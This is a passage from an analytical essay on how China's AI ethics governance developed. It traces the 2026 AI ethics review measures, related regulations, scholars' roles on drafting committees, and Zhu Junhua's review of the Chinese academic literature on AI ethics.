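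Du has since written about this sort of weakness. In *The Ethical Washing in AI and Its Governance*, published in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, Yang Jin and Du Yanyong (2025) define ethics washing by insincere motives and false results. They attribute it partly to companies' interests and partly to outside conditions, such as companies knowing more about their systems than others do. They conclude that preventing it requires changes in moral psychology as well as institutions. An ethics committee seems especially exposed to the gap in knowledge, because it depends on the project leader's account of the data and tests.

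Projects are also exempt from the outside examination if they already fall under registration, filing or licensing rules that include ethical requirements, such as those for generative AI. This avoids duplicate work, but its value as a safeguard depends on how seriously the officials handling the filings check the ethics. The measures set no penalties of their own and refer violations to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress.

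Some of Du's 2016 proposals match the measures more closely than others. The measures require developers to consider ethics throughout a project, which resembles Du's proposal to build ethics into products. The list of projects that need outside examination resembles Du's proposed limit on where AI is used, although the list adds a check, while Du's proposal could support a ban. The measures do not limit how intelligent a system may become. A very capable system can pass review if the reviewers think people can control it.

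The measures make the organisation that develops a system responsible for its review. The government also did not adopt the suggestion, made in the journal's debate over moral agency, that robots might share responsibility. In a *Legal Daily* interview about companion robots, *How "Mechanical Companions" Can Pass the Ethics and Safety Test* (2026), the law professor Zhang Li says that companies can't use a machine's "autonomous behaviour" to reduce their liability.

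### The rules in force in December 2026

The AI ethics review measures are in force, and the government is still working out how to apply them. In May it began a pilot programme in provinces with national zones for AI industry, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The *Beijing News* (2026) reported from a press conference that by late August the industry ministry was organising review in several cities. The general measures of 2023 still apply where the AI measures have no rule.

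Several other rules cover particular services. Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, date the rules on recommendation algorithms to March 2022 and those on synthetic media to January 2023. In *A Panorama of China's AI Regulations*, they explain that recommendation services that can influence public opinion must file their algorithms with the authorities and assess their safety. These services also may not use people's habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Rules on human-like AI services followed on 15 July 2026, with provisions on privacy, emotional dependence and ethics review.

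The 2023 measures on generative AI are also in regular use. The state broadcaster's website, 央视网, reported in *国家网信办：9—10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) that 1,245 generative services had completed filing by 31 October and that another 955 applications built on models already on file had registered.

| Year | Policy document and its status in December 2026 | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | | Chen on big data; Du on AI safety* |
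| 2017 | National AI plan (policy) | He on driverless cars |
| 2019 | Eight governance principles (guidance) | |
| 2021 | Ethical norms (guidance) | Wu and Du on principles and action |
| 2022 | Science ethics document (policy); recommendation algorithms (in force) | |
| 2023 | Synthetic media, generative AI and general ethics review (all in force) | |
| 2024 | | Chen on public responsibility; Zhang and Cao on shared responsibility; Shen on value alignment |
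| 2025 | Draft AI ethics measures (replaced in 2026) | Yang and Du on ethics washing* |
| 2026 | AI ethics review and human-like services (both in force) | |

Articles with an asterisk appeared in other journals. The table is a selection, so an empty cell does not mean that *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* printed nothing on governance that year.

The 2017 plan generally explains the sequence better than any article. It outlined a move from research and norms to a system of rules, and the draft AI measures appeared in its target year of 2025. Liang Zheng, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, gives a similar account of Chinese practice in a *People's Daily Overseas Edition* interview, *When Technology Challenges Ethics, How Can Governance Keep Up?* (2026). Liang says that when a new problem appears, officials should first check whether existing tools are enough. They can then issue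 guidance and wait for broad agreement before writing firmer regulations.

### Scholars on the committees

Scholars have influenced some Chinese policy on AI. Xue Lan, a specialist in science policy, chaired the committee that drafted the 2019 principles. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher, was the lead author of the *Beijing AI Principles*, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published the same year with government backing. Zhu Junhua says that the guidelines included most of the concerns of such prominent scholars because these scholars dominated the committees.

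Zeng's work is also an example of documented influence. The Beijing principles call for "optimizing symbiosis" between humans and AI. As a member of the expert group drafting UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, Zeng proposed "harmonious symbiosis" as a core value. Some representatives objected to the word "harmony", and the negotiators changed the phrase to "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". All 193 member states adopted the resulting recommendation. No comparable record links Wu and Du's article to a rule.

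Symbiosis appeared in the guidelines well before it appeared in the philosophers' articles. The journal published Zhao Bin and Tian Tianzeng's article on symbiosis and moral status in 2024 and Xia's on value symbiosis in 2025. The philosophers may have taken the idea from policy, from biology, or from the Chinese philosophy of harmony, the source of Zeng's principle.

The scholars on the committees were also mostly not the people who wrote the articles. Besides Xue and Zeng, Zhu Junhua's examples of influential scholars include the computer scientists Huang Tiejun and Chen Xiaoping, but only seven of the 262 articles in the review had an author from the natural sciences or engineering. Evidence that "scholars" shaped the guidelines is therefore weak evidence that the journal's philosophers did.

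Philosophers have some access to the people who write technical standards. *Risk Shifts and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence*, a Fudan University report by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026), lists as expert advisers both Duan Weiwen, who introduced the "quasi-subject", and Fan Kefeng of the national institute for electronics standards. They could easily have exchanged ideas, but the list doesn't show that any idea reached a standard.

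### What the wider literature shows

For the review, Zhu Junhua searched China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the main database of Chinese academic articles, for "AI ethics" in CSSCI journals from 2011 to 2020. The search found 328 articles, of which 262 were relevant. Zhu then coded the problems, examples and solutions in each.

| Problem | Articles | Solution | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 | Structural reform | 73 |
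| Equality | 95 | Legislation | 69 |
| Human agency | 88 | Defining values | 64 |
| Responsibility | 58 | Ethical principles | 52 |

Human agency here includes concern about whether AI might be a moral agent, so the journal's main question was also common elsewhere. More authors called for laws than for principles. The most popular solution was structural reform, which included ethics review committees and checks on algorithms. Other scholars had called for the same kind of institution before Wu and Du's article appeared, which makes it even harder to show that the article influenced the 2026 measures.

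Du has put more weight on ethics than these authors did. In a 2025 introduction to a group of articles in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, Du argued that ethical governance is more flexible than legal governance and will remain important for a long time. The 2026 measures combine the two, because a government rule requires the review and a committee makes the ethical judgement.

Of the 328 articles in Zhu's review, 289 date from 2020 and 36 from 2019, so the review mainly describes those two years, although it nominally covers a decade. It may also omit articles that discuss "governance" without using the term "AI ethics". Zhu doesn't report separate results for *Studies in Dialectics of Nature*, and Wu and Du's article came out four months after the review period ended.

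The 2017 national plan may have caused the surge in research by drawing scholars and funding to the subject. Zhu Dongyun and Chu Jianxun (2024), in *Research frontiers and trends of artificial intelligence research in China*, analysed CSSCI articles on AI in fields such as philosophy, management, education and law. They found that research began to develop in 2017 and grew explosively in 2018.

But their data start in 2017, so they can't show how fast research was growing before then. AlphaGo's victory in 2016 is another plausible cause. Zhu Junhua found it mentioned in 28 articles, more than any other example of an ethical problem with AI. Only 21 articles mentioned the government's 2019 principles, while 37 mentioned Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Authors can respond to a policy without citing it, but the figures don't suggest that most of them were commenting on official documents.

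Politics may have had more effect on what authors left out. Google appeared as an example of unethical AI in 41 articles, Facebook in 32 and Microsoft in 21. The most frequent Chinese examples were ByteDance in eight, Momo in seven and Baidu in five. Authors wrote very little about the government's own use of facial recognition or social credit systems. Zhu suggests that scholars may have avoided controversy or that journals may have filtered out criticism of domestic cases. Either would make the literature less useful to a government looking for faults in its own systems.

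Some writing openly follows policy. In the newspaper article *Jointly Advancing Global AI Ethics Governance*, Ding Yihao (2026), a professor of Marxism, quotes Xi Jinping and a Party resolution and derives proposals from them. One proposal is to build ethics review into every stage of development. Seven months earlier, the AI measures had required developers to consider ethics throughout the process. It would be unfair to judge the journal by newspaper commentary, which has different purposes from a philosophy article. But Shen Xiangping's article on value alignment in the journal also relied on an official phrase.

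Policy has also created work for ethicists, much as the compulsory course once did for teachers of dialectics of nature. Every AI ethics committee now needs someone with a background in ethics, and the measures encourage universities to train more such people. Scholars gained a national society for science and technology ethics in November 2026 (*Guangming Daily*, 2026).
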